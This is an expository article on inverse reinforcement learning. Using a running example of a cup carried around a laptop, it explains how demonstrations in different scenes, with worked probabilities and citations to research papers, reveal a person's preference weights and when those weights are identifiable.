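# Inferring what a person cares about from changes in their demonstrations

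## Demonstrations, features and rewards

In learning from demonstration, a person (the demonstrator) teaches a machine (the learner) a task by performing it while the machine records. The demonstrator does not have to write any rules, but also seldom states everything that matters to them. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for recovering some of what was left unstated. IRL assumes that the demonstrator was trying to do well by some measure, and the learner infers that measure from the demonstrator's behaviour.

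Suppose a demonstrator carries a cup of coffee across a table. They move the cup in a straight line when the table is clear, but take it around a laptop when one is in the way. The instruction is "move the cup to the other side" both times, and the demonstrator never mentions laptops. A learner that will take over the task has to infer from these demonstrations that laptops matter.

A state describes the situation at one moment, here the position of the cup and of everything else on the table. An action is what the demonstrator does next, such as moving the cup one step to the left. A trajectory, written τ, is a sequence of states and actions, and a demonstration is one recorded trajectory. The scene is the situation in which a demonstration starts, including the objects present. Most of the literature models these as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the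 present state and action. The model also has a reward function, which scores states or actions, and a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies the reward function and the machine searches for behaviour that earns a high total reward. IRL instead infers the reward function from demonstrations.

Few people could write down their own reward function. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses driving as an example. A driver trades off speed, following distance, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could drive, but did not believe they could state this trade-off exactly. They assumed that the reward is linear in a known list of features, R(s) = w·φ(s), with unknown weights w. A feature is a measurable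 aspect of a state or trajectory, and its weight determines how much it adds to or subtracts from the reward. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. Summing the feature values over a trajectory τ gives the totals φ(τ), so the trajectory's reward is w·φ(τ).

The cup example needs two features. One counts steps, which add up to the length of the path, and the other counts the steps that pass near the laptop. The direct path has length 10 and passes near the laptop for 4 steps, and the detour has length 12 and never passes near it. With a weight of −1 on each feature and no discounting, the direct path earns −10 − 4 = −14 and the detour earns −12, so the detour is better by 2. Without the laptop, the direct path earns −10 and the detour still earns −12, so the direct path is better by 2. The same weights therefore produce both the straight line when the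 table is clear and the curve when the laptop is on it.

### Copying the behaviour or inferring the reward

A learner can copy demonstrations without using rewards. In behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation, it fits a policy (a rule that assigns actions to states) so that the policy's actions are as close as possible to the recorded ones. Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, express this as minimising the average squared distance between the two sets of actions, given the state and the instruction. They add that a policy fitted this way cannot reliably generalise to states or instructions outside the recordings.

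The cup example shows why. If the laptop is moved beside the old detour, 4 of the detour's 12 steps pass near it. A learner that has memorised "laptop on the table, therefore curve to the right" still takes the detour and carries the coffee past the laptop. A learner that has learned the reward weights calculates a total reward of −16 for the detour and −10 for the direct path, so it goes straight. Abbeel and Ng made the same point about highway driving, where repeating a driver's path fails because the traffic is different each time.

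Changes in the machine raise the same difficulty. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of both fields, describes an experiment that Fu and colleagues published in 2018 with a simulated four-legged "ant". An ant trained by an adversarial imitation method failed completely once the experimenters disabled two of its legs. A second method inferred a reward that did not depend on the original body, and with that reward the disabled ant could learn to crawl.

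Imitation is still useful where the same situations recur, because it takes less computation when the learner never has to plan. A learned reward also carries over to new scenes whether or not it is correct. If a learner wrongly gives weight to the colour of the table, it will repeat that error in every scene.

### Matching features

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They wanted to use it to teach machines skilled behaviour and to find out what natural systems are optimising. They also found that many rewards fit the same behaviour, a problem that has occupied the field since. To choose among these rewards, they used the heuristic of picking the one under which the observed behaviour outperforms the alternatives by the largest margin.

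Abbeel and Ng found a way around the obstacle for the first of those uses. The feature expectations μ(π) of a policy π are the average discounted totals of each feature when one follows π. Because the reward is linear in the features, the policy's expected reward is w·μ(π), so two policies with the same feature expectations have the same expected reward whatever w is. A learner that matches the demonstrator's feature expectations therefore does as well as the demonstrator, as measured by the demonstrator's own reward, without knowing w. If the learner's feature expectations are only within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, their expected rewards differ by at most ε for every weight vector of length 1 or less.

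Their algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. In each round, it finds the weights under which the demonstrator outscores every policy found so far by the widest possible margin, computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list. Once no choice of weights leaves a margin above ε, some mixture of the listed policies comes within ε of the demonstrator's feature expectations. Abbeel and Ng proved that the procedure stops after a bounded number of rounds. They also proved that, with k features, m ≥ 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ) demonstrations are enough for the result to hold with probability at least 1 − δ. This bound is attractive because it does not depend on the number of states. However, it is a loose worst-case bound. With two features, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it gives about 175,000 demonstrations, far more than a person would provide in practice.

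Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm does not necessarily recover the true reward, which is the more serious limit when inferring what a person cares about. The weights it computes along the way are tools for finding a policy. That is enough if the machine only has to move cups, but not if someone wants to know whether the demonstrator cares about laptops.

### A model of imperfect choice

Real demonstrators are also inconsistent. Say the demonstrator crosses the table ten times with the laptop in place, takes the detour nine times and once goes straight. No fixed set of weights makes the detour strictly better and also explains the tenth trip, if one assumes that people always choose the best path. The usual repair is the noisily rational model, also called the Boltzmann model:

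P(τ) ∝ exp(β w·φ(τ))

The probability of a trajectory rises exponentially with its reward. Dividing the right-hand side by Z, the sum of the same expression over all available trajectories, turns it into a probability. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the demonstrator favours trajectories with higher reward. With only the two routes, and weights of −1, the detour's advantage of 2 gives it a probability of 88% at β = 1. This rises to 99.8% at β = 3 and falls to 55% at β = 0.1, and at β = 0 both routes are equally likely. These probabilities depend only on the product of β and w, so a demonstrator who cares twice as much and chooses half as carefully behaves the same way. Most methods therefore fix β, often at 1, and estimate w. People's errors may not follow this pattern, but under this model one odd trip no longer refutes a preference.

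### Maximum-entropy IRL

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, arrived at this formula, with β = 1, by starting from feature matching. They objected that matching alone allows too many different behaviours. The ten trips have an average length of 11.8 steps and average 0.4 steps near the laptop. If there were also a 12-step detour round the far side of the laptop, any split of the nine detours between the two sides would reproduce both averages. The learner could always detour to the left, even though the features give no reason to prefer that side.

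They chose the probability distribution over paths with the greatest entropy among those that reproduce the demonstrated averages, because this choice adds no assumptions beyond those averages. It gives the two detours 45% each. In general, this distribution has the exponential form above, in which paths of equal reward are equally likely, and the feature weights are the numbers that make its averages match the demonstrated ones.

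The learner then finds the weights by maximum likelihood, choosing the w that makes the recorded trips most probable. For each feature, the slope of the log-likelihood is the demonstrated average minus the model's expected average under the current weights. In the earlier case with two routes, the weight on length is held at −1 and the weight on the laptop starts at 0. The model then gives the direct path a probability of 88%, so the expected number of steps near the laptop is 3.52, while the demonstrator averaged 0.4. The slope is −3.12, so the learner lowers the laptop weight. At −1 the expected number is 0.48, which is still slightly too high. The search stops at about −1.05, where the two averages agree.

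Two features of this small calculation also apply to larger ones. The weight on length had to be fixed beforehand, because a choice between two routes gives only one comparison, which is not enough to determine two weights. And if all ten trips had been detours, no finite weight would have fit best, because the likelihood keeps rising as the laptop's weight falls towards minus infinity. From a few perfectly consistent demonstrations, we can therefore infer a good deal about the direction of a preference but hardly anything about its strength. Ziebart and colleagues used an update rule that tends to keep the weights small in magnitude. This is a common remedy, but the size of the estimate then depends partly on the rule.

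With real road maps or robot arms, the learner cannot list every path, because the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues therefore compute the expected feature totals in two sweeps. The first works backwards from the possible end states to get the probability of each action in each state. The second works forwards from the start to get how often the model visits each state. The method is exact when each action has only one possible outcome in a given state. Otherwise the 2008 version is an approximation, and Rawat and Rust note that it can make the modelled person look too fond of risk, because it mixes up randomness in the world with randomness in the person's choices. Ziebart and colleagues corrected this in 2010 with a version that counts only the randomness in the choices.

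The test in the 2008 paper used GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in and around Pittsburgh. The traces covered more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks, and the researchers cut them into about 13,000 trips. They described each route by 22 features, such as miles of interstate or the number of hard left turns. After discarding about 30% of the trips as too short, too cyclic or too noisy, they trained the model on a fifth of the remainder and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their origins and destinations alone. The most likely route under the fitted model shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. The figure was 72.4% for a model that always picks the fastest road, and 77.3% for an older IRL model that applies the exponential formula to one turn at a time instead of to whole routes.

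So the weights do capture something beyond the wish to arrive quickly, though the gain over the rival IRL model is small. Rawat and Rust overstate the result when they report that nearly 80% of paths were predicted correctly. That figure is a share of distance, and only 53% of the predicted routes matched the real one over at least nine tenths of its length. The researchers also fitted a single set of weights to 25 drivers, and such an average need not describe any of them.

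### The same formula in economics

Economists had been inferring preferences from behaviour for much longer. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of demand on what consumers choose, an approach later known as revealed preference. Daniel McFadden modelled choices between discrete options probabilistically in 1973, and in 1987 John Rust extended this approach to sequences of choices in which each decision affects the next. Econometricians call these dynamic discrete choice models. Under their standard assumptions, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q/σ), where Q is the value of taking the action and choosing well afterwards, and σ corresponds to 1/β. Rawat and Rust show that these models are mathematically almost the same as the 2010 version of maximum-entropy IRL.

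The two models explain the tenth trip with the cup differently. In the econometric model, people always choose what is best for them, and their choices look random only because the observer cannot see all their reasons. For example, the cup may have been empty on that trip. In Bayesian IRL, a variant from 2007, the trip is a mistake. Both models give the same probabilities for a single choice between two routes, so counting detours cannot show which explanation is right.

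Economists also mostly want the reward so they can predict behaviour under conditions that have never occurred, while IRL researchers mostly want it so they can build a machine that acts well. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 study in which Gillingham and colleagues estimated what Danish car owners want under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, then used the estimate to predict what they would do under other rates, for which past data offered little guide. The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of estimated a reward with 360 million parameters from 110 million Google Maps trips, and improved the quality of the recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

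### Two meanings of "feature preference"

So far, a preference has meant a weight, and Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) use the word in this sense in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*. They simulated two experts who cross a grid of grass, rock, water and plain tiles. The experts share the same features and differ only in their weight vector w. One strongly prefers to walk on grass and the other on rock. The learner received ten unlabelled trajectories from each expert, all shuffled together, and had to sort them into groups and estimate a weight vector for each group.

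For Peng and colleagues, a preference instead concerns which features belong in the state abstraction, a reduced description of the scene that keeps only the features treated as relevant. In their example, the task is "throw away the can" and the demonstrator is a cautious person who avoids electronics. A learner that relies only on the instruction keeps the can and the bin and drops the laptop and the drill. No amount of fitting can then teach the policy to avoid the electronics, because it cannot respond to objects missing from its description of the scene.

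In the formula R = w·φ, the first kind of preference changes a number in w, while the second changes which entries φ has. The two are easy to confuse, partly because leaving a feature out has the same effect on the reward as giving it a weight of zero, and partly because ordinary phrases express both at once. "Avoid electronics" implies both that φ includes electronics and that their weight is negative. Peng and colleagues use the phrase only to determine which objects the learner keeps. The learner then has to learn from the demonstrations, by cloning, that the cautious person avoids electronics.

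## The argument from a change in behaviour to a preference

Under the same instruction, the demonstrator moved the coffee cup straight across the table when it was clear and around the laptop when there was one. Most people would conclude that this person wants to keep coffee away from laptops. The full argument for that conclusion has six premises, and each of them can be false.

1. *The demonstrator behaved differently on two occasions.* This is false if someone knocked the camera between the trips, so that a straight path looks curved in the recording.
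2. *The instruction does not account for the difference.* This is false if the demonstrator was told on the second trip to stay off the left half of the table.
3. *Physical constraints do not account for it.* This is false if the laptop's raised screen stood across the direct path and the cup could not get through.
4. *Chance does not account for it.* This is false if the demonstrator strays from the straight line on one trip in eight, whatever is on the table, and this was one of those trips.
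5. *A change in belief, skill or attention does not account for it.* This is false if the demonstrator mistook the laptop for a hot plate.
6. *The learner can represent the feature that varied.* This is false if the learner's list of features contains only the length of the path and the tilt of the cup.

If all six hold, the learner concludes that the demonstrator has a preference about the feature that varied. It determines the direction of the preference by comparing the route taken with the route passed up. The detour has fewer steps near the laptop, so the preference is for staying away from the laptop.

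Inferring a preference from a change in behaviour means eliminating other explanations, so the inference is only as good as the list of alternatives. Peng and colleagues automate the first step with a program that flags a pair of demonstrations when the two trajectories are more than a set distance apart and the instruction alone yields the same state abstraction for both scenes. They then assume that a hidden preference explains the difference, and the program prompts a language model to suggest what the preference might be. This check does not rule out a blocked path, a slip or a misunderstanding.

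People seem to allow for physical constraints from a very early age. *Sharing the World*, an article on the social side of consciousness, describes an experiment by Csibra and colleagues in which infants watched a small ball jump repeatedly over an obstacle to reach a larger ball. After the obstacle was removed, 9-month-olds expected the small ball to go straight to the large one and were surprised if it kept jumping. We would expect this if they had attributed the jumps to the obstacle and not to a fondness for jumping.

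The premises also assume that only one feature varied. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, give the example of Alice, who orders a boxed lunch with an eggplant sandwich. If hers was the only box with eggplant, she probably likes eggplant. If it was also the only box with a cookie, she may just have wanted the cookie. Similarly, if the laptop always has a stack of papers beside it, the demonstrator may be protecting the papers. The learner can then conclude that at least one of the two matters, but not which.

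### Kinds of contrast

A learner can use several kinds of contrast to infer a preference. In a contrast between scenes, the demonstrator does the same task with different objects present, as with the laptop and the clear table. A contrast against a reference trajectory needs only one demonstration, which the learner compares with the path it would expect without the preference, such as the shortest one. In a contrast across repetitions, the demonstrator does the task several times and the learner looks at which features stay steady and which vary. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses this contrast. A contrast over time compares a person's earlier and later behaviour in the same scene. Here, a difference may also come from practice or a change of taste.

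Social psychologists have used a similar scheme since the 1960s to describe how people explain each other's behaviour. Cheng and Novick (1990), in *A Probabilistic Contrast Model of Causal Induction*, trace it to Harold Kelley, who proposed in 1967 that people attribute an effect to whatever is present when the effect is present and absent when it is absent. John Stuart Mill had described much the same method in 1843. In Kelley's version, an observer considers whether the person responds this way to other things (distinctiveness) and to the same thing on other occasions (consistency), and whether other people do so too (consensus).

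A person who detours around laptops every time, and around nothing else, scores high on distinctiveness and consistency. Consensus then shows how personal the preference is. If everyone detours around laptops, Kelley's model attributes the detour to the laptop. If hardly anyone else does, the model attributes it to the combination of the laptop and this particular person. A learner that watches a single demonstrator has no information about consensus, which matters a good deal if it later serves someone else but hardly at all if it only ever carries that person's coffee.

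### The contrast in numbers

Bayes' rule shows how much each trip contributes. The probability of a hypothesis after an observation is proportional to its probability beforehand (the prior) multiplied by the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true (the likelihood). Consider three hypotheses about the demonstrator:

- *No preference about laptops*: a weight of −1 on length and 0 on the laptop, with a prior of 0.8.
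- *Avoids laptops*: a weight of −1 on both, with a prior of 0.1.
- *Likes roundabout paths*: a weight of +1 on length and 0 on the laptop, with a prior of 0.1.

The routes and their lengths are the same as in the earlier example, so one route is better than the other by 2 under every hypothesis and in both scenes. With β = 1, the demonstrator therefore takes the better route with probability 0.88 and the worse one with probability 0.12.

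Suppose the learner first sees a detour around the laptop. For "no preference", the prior times the likelihood is 0.8 × 0.119 = 0.095. For each of the other two it is 0.1 × 0.881 = 0.088. Dividing each of the three products by their sum, 0.27, gives the second row of the table. Each later row repeats the calculation, using the previous row as the prior.

| Observed so far | No preference about laptops | Avoids laptops | Likes roundabout paths |
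|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A detour around the laptop | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| The same, plus a direct path on the clear table | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Two such pairs of trips | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.02 |

The detour alone cannot separate "avoids laptops" from "likes roundabout paths", because both make it equally likely. Even after ten detours, they would each have a probability of about 0.5, with "no preference" close to zero. One straight trip across the clear table does separate them. Someone who likes roundabout paths would go straight there only 12% of the time, so the probability of that hypothesis drops from 0.32 after the one detour to 0.06.

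The trip with the clear table, however, does not help the learner choose between "no preference" and "avoids laptops", because both predict a direct path. Only the trips with the laptop change the odds between them. Each detour multiplies the odds in favour of "avoids laptops" by e², or about 7.4. The odds start at 1 to 8 and reach 0.9 to 1 after the first pair of trips, which leaves "no preference" slightly ahead. A second detour raises them to 6.8 to 1. The learner therefore needs repeated detours to rule out chance, and the clear table to rule out a general taste for curves.

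Cheng and Novick's contrast shows the same thing more directly. It is the probability of an effect when a factor is present minus its probability when the factor is absent. If the demonstrator avoids laptops, the contrast for detours is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. Under both rival hypotheses the contrast is zero, because the laptop doesn't change how often the demonstrator detours. It is 0.12 − 0.12 if the demonstrator has no preference and 0.88 − 0.88 if they like roundabout paths.

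These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If the demonstrator chooses more carefully, with β = 3, a single pair of trips raises "avoids laptops" to 0.98. If the prior for "avoids laptops" is 0.01 instead of 0.1, with the difference going to "no preference", two pairs at β = 1 raise it only to 0.36. The calculation also multiplies the likelihoods of separate trips. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, justify this step by assuming that demonstrations are independent once the reward and the scene are fixed. A demonstrator who repeats yesterday's route out of habit breaks that assumption, and ten of their trips may provide little more evidence than one.

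Bayes' rule also makes the premise about physical constraints precise. If a wall blocks the direct path, everyone takes the detour, so the likelihood is 1 under all three hypotheses and the probabilities don't change. Jern and colleagues make the same point with candy. Someone who takes four pieces, one of them candy X, over a single piece of something else would probably have done so whatever they thought of X, whereas someone who takes one piece of X when four other kinds were on offer has revealed much more. An observer who considers how likely the behaviour is for a person with the trait, but not for everyone else, makes the mistake psychologists call pseudo-diagnostic inference.

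Jern and colleagues also tested whether people reason in this way. In one experiment, participants ranked 47 choices by how strongly each suggested a preference for a particular item. A model that applied Bayes' rule to an exponential choice formula, much like the one used here, made predictions in line with their rankings. In another experiment, participants did not expect the people they were judging to choose perfectly. So the noisily rational model is a reasonable account of how people interpret choices, but these results do not show that it correctly describes how people make them.

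### Choosing the next scene

Even at 0.86, "avoids laptops" may misdescribe what the learner has found. The demonstrator may avoid all electronics, or clutter of any kind. A laptop is both, so the contrast with the clear table fits all three descriptions equally well, however often it is repeated. To tell them apart, the learner has to change the scene, for instance by putting a metal pan or a drill where the laptop stood. If each hypothesis assigns −1 to every step near an object of the relevant kind, the favoured routes are as follows.

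| On the direct path | Avoids laptops | Avoids electronics | Avoids clutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Direct | Direct | Direct |
| Laptop | Detour | Detour | Detour |
| Metal pan | Direct | Direct | Detour |
| Drill | Direct | Detour | Detour |

A useful scene is one where the remaining hypotheses disagree about what the demonstrator will do. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure this disagreement by the expected information gain of a scene ξ:

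EIG(ξ) = E[log p(τ | w, ξ) − log p(τ | ξ)]

In practice the learner draws several weight vectors w from its current beliefs and simulates the trips τ that a person with each set of weights would take. It then compares each trip's probability under the weights that produced it with its average probability under all the weights drawn. When all the weight vectors predict the same behaviour, the two probabilities are equal and the gain is zero.

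With the three hypotheses equally likely and β = 1, another trip past the laptop or across the clear table has an expected information gain of 0 bits, while a trip past the pan or the drill has an expected gain of 0.43 bits. Suppose the learner tries the pan and the demonstrator goes straight past it. The probability of "avoids clutter" falls from 0.33 to 0.06, and the probabilities of the other two hypotheses rise to 0.47 each. A second trip past the pan would now have an expected gain of only 0.12 bits, compared with 0.47 bits for the drill, so the learner tries the drill next. If the demonstrator detours around it, "avoids electronics" becomes the most probable hypothesis.

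A demonstrator's behaviour can be hard to predict without revealing what they care about, so the simpler rule of picking the least predictable scene can go badly wrong. Suppose a table has a wall across the middle and two detours of equal length, one on each side. The demonstrator goes left half the time and right half the time, which is as unpredictable as a choice between two routes can be, but neither choice reveals anything about laptops. Bajgar and colleagues found an extreme case in a simulated grid with a "jail" square that had no escape. All actions in the jail have the same result, so a demonstrator there picks among them at random. An earlier method that looks for uncertain actions, proposed by Kweon and colleagues in 2023, requested demonstrations starting in the jail every time and learned nothing. The method based on information gain outperformed it and the other baselines, though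 the demonstrators were also simulated.

Repeated demonstrations in one scene can fail to reveal what a person cares about, even when the scene is rich. Kleine Buening and colleagues use mazes in which the expert walks to the nearest of three goal squares while avoiding lava. However often the learner watches one fixed maze, it only sees the expert walk to the nearest goal. Their algorithm changes the maze between demonstrations, and it found all three goals and most of the lava squares from three demonstrations. They point out that creating a new environment may only require moving an object or adding an obstacle, as is the case for a table with a laptop on it.

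People also have some sense of which observations would be informative. In *People use inverse planning to rationally seek social information from objects*, Schachner told participants that a stranger had chosen one object from each of two sets. Both choices were hidden, and she asked which one would help participants learn more about the stranger if revealed. They preferred larger sets to smaller ones, and sets that varied in style to sets that varied only in colour.

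The best next scene also depends on the learner's purpose. A later paper, *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes the aim of learning the reward from that of producing a machine that acts well. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise chooses the starting state of the next demonstration either to reduce uncertainty about the reward or to improve the machine's performance. Kleine Buening and colleagues aim to improve performance, so they choose the scene with the highest expected regret, meaning the reward that the machine would lose by acting as well as it can on its present beliefs instead of knowing the true reward. They consider demonstrations wasted on reducing uncertainty that would never affect the machine's behaviour.

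The two aims can require different demonstrations when the strength of a preference is uncertain. Suppose the learner is sure that the demonstrator avoids laptops but not whether the weight is −1 or −3. On the usual table, the detour is better in either case, so a machine that only has to carry cups there needs no further demonstrations. Someone who wants to know how much the demonstrator cares can find out more by lengthening the detour to 18 steps, so that it earns −18. With a weight of −1, the direct path earns −14, so the demonstrator will probably go straight. With a weight of −3, the direct path earns −22, so they will probably still go around.

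Amin and Singh (2016) use the same method in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, an agent always walks to square x, so the learner cannot tell whether a second square, y, is also rewarding, but moving the walls reveals this. Another layout shows that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which limits how much better x can be. Their algorithm compares layouts by the least informative result each could produce, and picks the layout whose least informative result rules out the most candidate rewards. They proved that this greedy rule needs only slightly more experiments than the best possible strategy.

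All of these methods choose scenes by comparing the hypotheses the learner already has. If the demonstrator had gone around the metal pan, the learner in the example would have concluded that the demonstrator avoids clutter. A person who avoids metal objects would also have gone around the pan, and around the laptop if its case is metal, but the learner did not have that hypothesis. A ceramic bowl would have been a better choice than the pan.

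## When a change of situation reveals the reward

Even with the right list of features and enough data to calculate exactly how often the demonstrator takes each route, a learner usually cannot determine their reward from one situation, because many rewards produce the same behaviour. A reward is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind leave only one candidate, apart from differences that have no practical effect. Data from two or more situations often make the reward identifiable, provided that the demonstrator wanted the same things in all of them.

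### Different rewards, same behaviour

If every state has a reward of zero, any behaviour is optimal, including whatever the demonstrator did. Amin and Singh point out that if a learner assumes only that choices are optimal, it can never rule this reward out, however many environments it tries. It also cannot determine the scale of the reward, since doubling every weight leaves the best route unchanged. The noisily rational model removes both limitations. A demonstrator with zero reward would pick between two routes at random, and doubling the weights in the original laptop scene would raise the share of detours from 88% to 98%. But the learner can use these differences to infer the reward's scale only because it fixed β beforehand.

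Most of the theory assumes that the process never ends, so a constant added to the reward of every step keeps accruing after the cup has arrived and doesn't change which route is best. If rewards stop accruing on arrival, the constant can matter. A bonus of 1 per step would then cancel the penalty for a longer route, and the demonstrator would have no reason to prefer the shorter one.

Rewards can also move between time steps. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell showed that, for any function h of the state, adding γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward for going from s to s′ leaves the best behaviour unchanged. This is called potential shaping, and h is the potential. Let h be 3 near the laptop and 0 elsewhere, with no discounting (γ = 1). The demonstrator earns 3 on coming near the laptop and loses 3 on leaving. The direct path still earns −10 − 4 + 3 − 3 = −14, and the detour still earns −12. So the learner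 cannot tell a demonstrator who only dislikes being near laptops from one who also enjoys arriving at them and dislikes leaving them as much as they enjoy arriving.

The most important ambiguity on a coffee table comes from features that always occur together. Say the laptop's owner sits beside it, so that the direct path passes near both for 4 steps and the detour passes near neither. The totals for length, steps near the laptop and steps near the person are (10, 4, 4) for the direct path and (12, 0, 0) for the detour. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the general rule that if some weighted combination of the features has the same total for every option, the learner can never recover the weights along that combination. Laptop steps minus person steps is zero on both routes, so the learner can lower one weight and raise the other by the same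 amount without changing any prediction. Weights of −1 on the laptop and 0 on the person fit as well as 0 and −1, or −3 and +2.

### One free number per state

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out every reward that fits a given pattern of behaviour. For a noisily rational demonstrator in a single environment, all of them have the form

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′) + v(s)

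where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The policy π(a|s) is the probability that the demonstrator takes action a in state s, and T(s′|s,a) is the probability that this action leads to s′. The discount factor is γ, as before, and λ corresponds to 1/β, so a larger λ means more random behaviour. The last ingredient, v(s), is the value of state s: the total discounted reward the demonstrator can expect from there on, plus a bonus, scaled by λ, for varied choices.

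The formula follows from two facts about the model. The value of an action, Q(s,a), is the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state, so Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′). The log-probability of an action, multiplied by λ, is Q minus the value of the current state, so λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − v(s). Substituting for Q and solving for r gives the formula.

With enough observation the learner knows π and T, but it cannot determine v from this one environment. Cao and colleagues proved that *any* choice of v gives a reward that produces exactly the observed behaviour. With 100 states and 4 actions, for example, there are 400 rewards to find. The probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the behaviour supplies only 3 independent numbers per state, or 300 in all. The other 100 are the values v(s), one per state. This ambiguity arises because a person may choose an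 action for its own sake or for where it leads, and the choice reflects the two combined.

In a small example, the cup is either near the laptop or away from it, and at each step the demonstrator leaves it in place or moves it to the other place. Here λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. The demonstrator takes the cup away 88% of the time when it is near the laptop, and keeps it away 88% of the time when it is already away. The table gives the rewards for three choices of v. Its last column shows how often the demonstrator would take the cup away from the laptop if γ were 0, so that only the present step counted.

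| Choice of v | Keep it near | Take it away | Keep it away | Bring it near | Taken away if γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in both places | −2.13 | −0.13 | −0.13 | −2.13 | 88% |
| 10 near, 0 away | −1.13 | 9.87 | −0.13 | −11.13 | over 99.9% |
| 0 near, 2.22 away | −2.13 | −2.13 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 50% |

The three rows give very different accounts of what the demonstrator cares about. In the top row, the demonstrator dislikes actions that leave the cup near the laptop. In the middle row, they get a large reward from the act of rescuing the cup. In the bottom row, the reward depends only on the cup's current position, so moving the cup is rewarded one step later. All three predict the same 88% at γ = 0.9, but their predictions differ once the demonstrator no longer values future reward.

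A known deadline can provide this contrast within a single situation. On the last step of a task, if nothing depends on where the cup ends up, the demonstrator behaves as they would with γ = 0. Cao and colleagues proved that changes in behaviour as a deadline approaches can identify the reward up to a constant, provided that the learner knows what each final state is worth and the demonstrator can reach the various states in sufficiently different ways in the time available.

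The learner can also narrow the choice by assuming that the reward depends only on the state, which leaves only the bottom row of the three. Cao and colleagues found that, under this assumption and when every action has one certain outcome, a single situation is enough if a chain connects any two states, with the demonstrator able to choose between each neighbouring pair in the chain from some common state. But the assumption is false if the demonstrator dislikes the act of moving the cup, and their behaviour may give no sign of this.

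### Adding a second situation

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider two demonstrators who share a reward but differ in their dynamics T or their discount factor γ. They could equally be one person on two occasions. The formula has to give the same r(s,a) for both, which yields one equation for each state and action:

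v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s′|s,a) v₁(s′) − v₂(s) + γ₂ Σ T₂(s′|s,a) v₂(s′) = λ log π₂(a|s) − λ log π₁(a|s)

The right-hand side of these equations comes from observed behaviour. The unknowns are the values of every state in both situations, so there are 2|S| of them, where |S| is the number of states. Rolland and colleagues stack the equations' coefficients into a matrix and compute its rank, which is the number of independent equations. They proved that the learner can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2|S| − 1. The rank can never reach 2|S|, because adding a constant to the reward shifts the values in both situations without changing behaviour.

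In the cup example, changing γ from 0.9 to 0 gives four equations with rank 3, which is the required 2 × 2 − 1. Only one of the rewards in the table can then fit both situations. The rank depends only on the dynamics and the discount factors, so the learner can check whether a pair of situations could reveal the reward before observing anyone. Cao and colleagues had already given an equivalent condition, but in a form that is hard to check.

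The condition can fail even when the situations differ. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) offers one way to see this. If shaping the true reward with one potential in the first situation and another in the second gives the same altered reward, the demonstrator's behaviour fits that altered reward in both situations, and the learner cannot reject it. The theorem also covers only rewards that depend on the state and the action. If the reward may also depend on the resulting state, potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged whatever the dynamics, so rearranging the table would not expose the shaping, though changing the discount factor could.

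With linear features, the learner looks for d weights instead of a separate reward for every state and action. Rolland and colleagues add equations requiring the reward to equal w·φ(s,a), which brings the number of unknowns to 2|S| + d. If some weighting of the features gives the same value for every state and action, the reward can be determined only up to an added constant, and the required rank is 2|S| + d − 1. Otherwise, a rank of 2|S| + d determines the reward exactly. Rolland and colleagues assume that no feature is a weighted sum of the others, which excludes cases where a laptop and a person could never be apart. If the two have only happened to appear together so far, a new scene can separate them.

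### Separating the laptop from the person

In the earlier scene, the laptop and its owner are at the table together. The weight on length stays at −1 and β at 1, and the other two weights are written as penalties per step, p_L for the laptop and p_P for the person. The detour adds 2 to the path length and avoids 4 steps near both, so its advantage is 4(p_L + p_P) − 2. The demonstrator takes it 88% of the time, which under the noisily rational model means an advantage of 2. The penalties therefore sum to 1, and more trips in this scene would only confirm that sum, without showing how it is split between p_L and p_P.

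Now the owner goes to lunch and leaves the laptop behind. The detour's advantage becomes 4p_L − 2. The demonstrator would still take the detour 88% of the time if the whole penalty came from the laptop, but only 12% of the time if it all came from the person. They take it 50% of the time, so the advantage is 0 and p_L is 0.5. Since p_L and p_P sum to 1, p_P is also 0.5.

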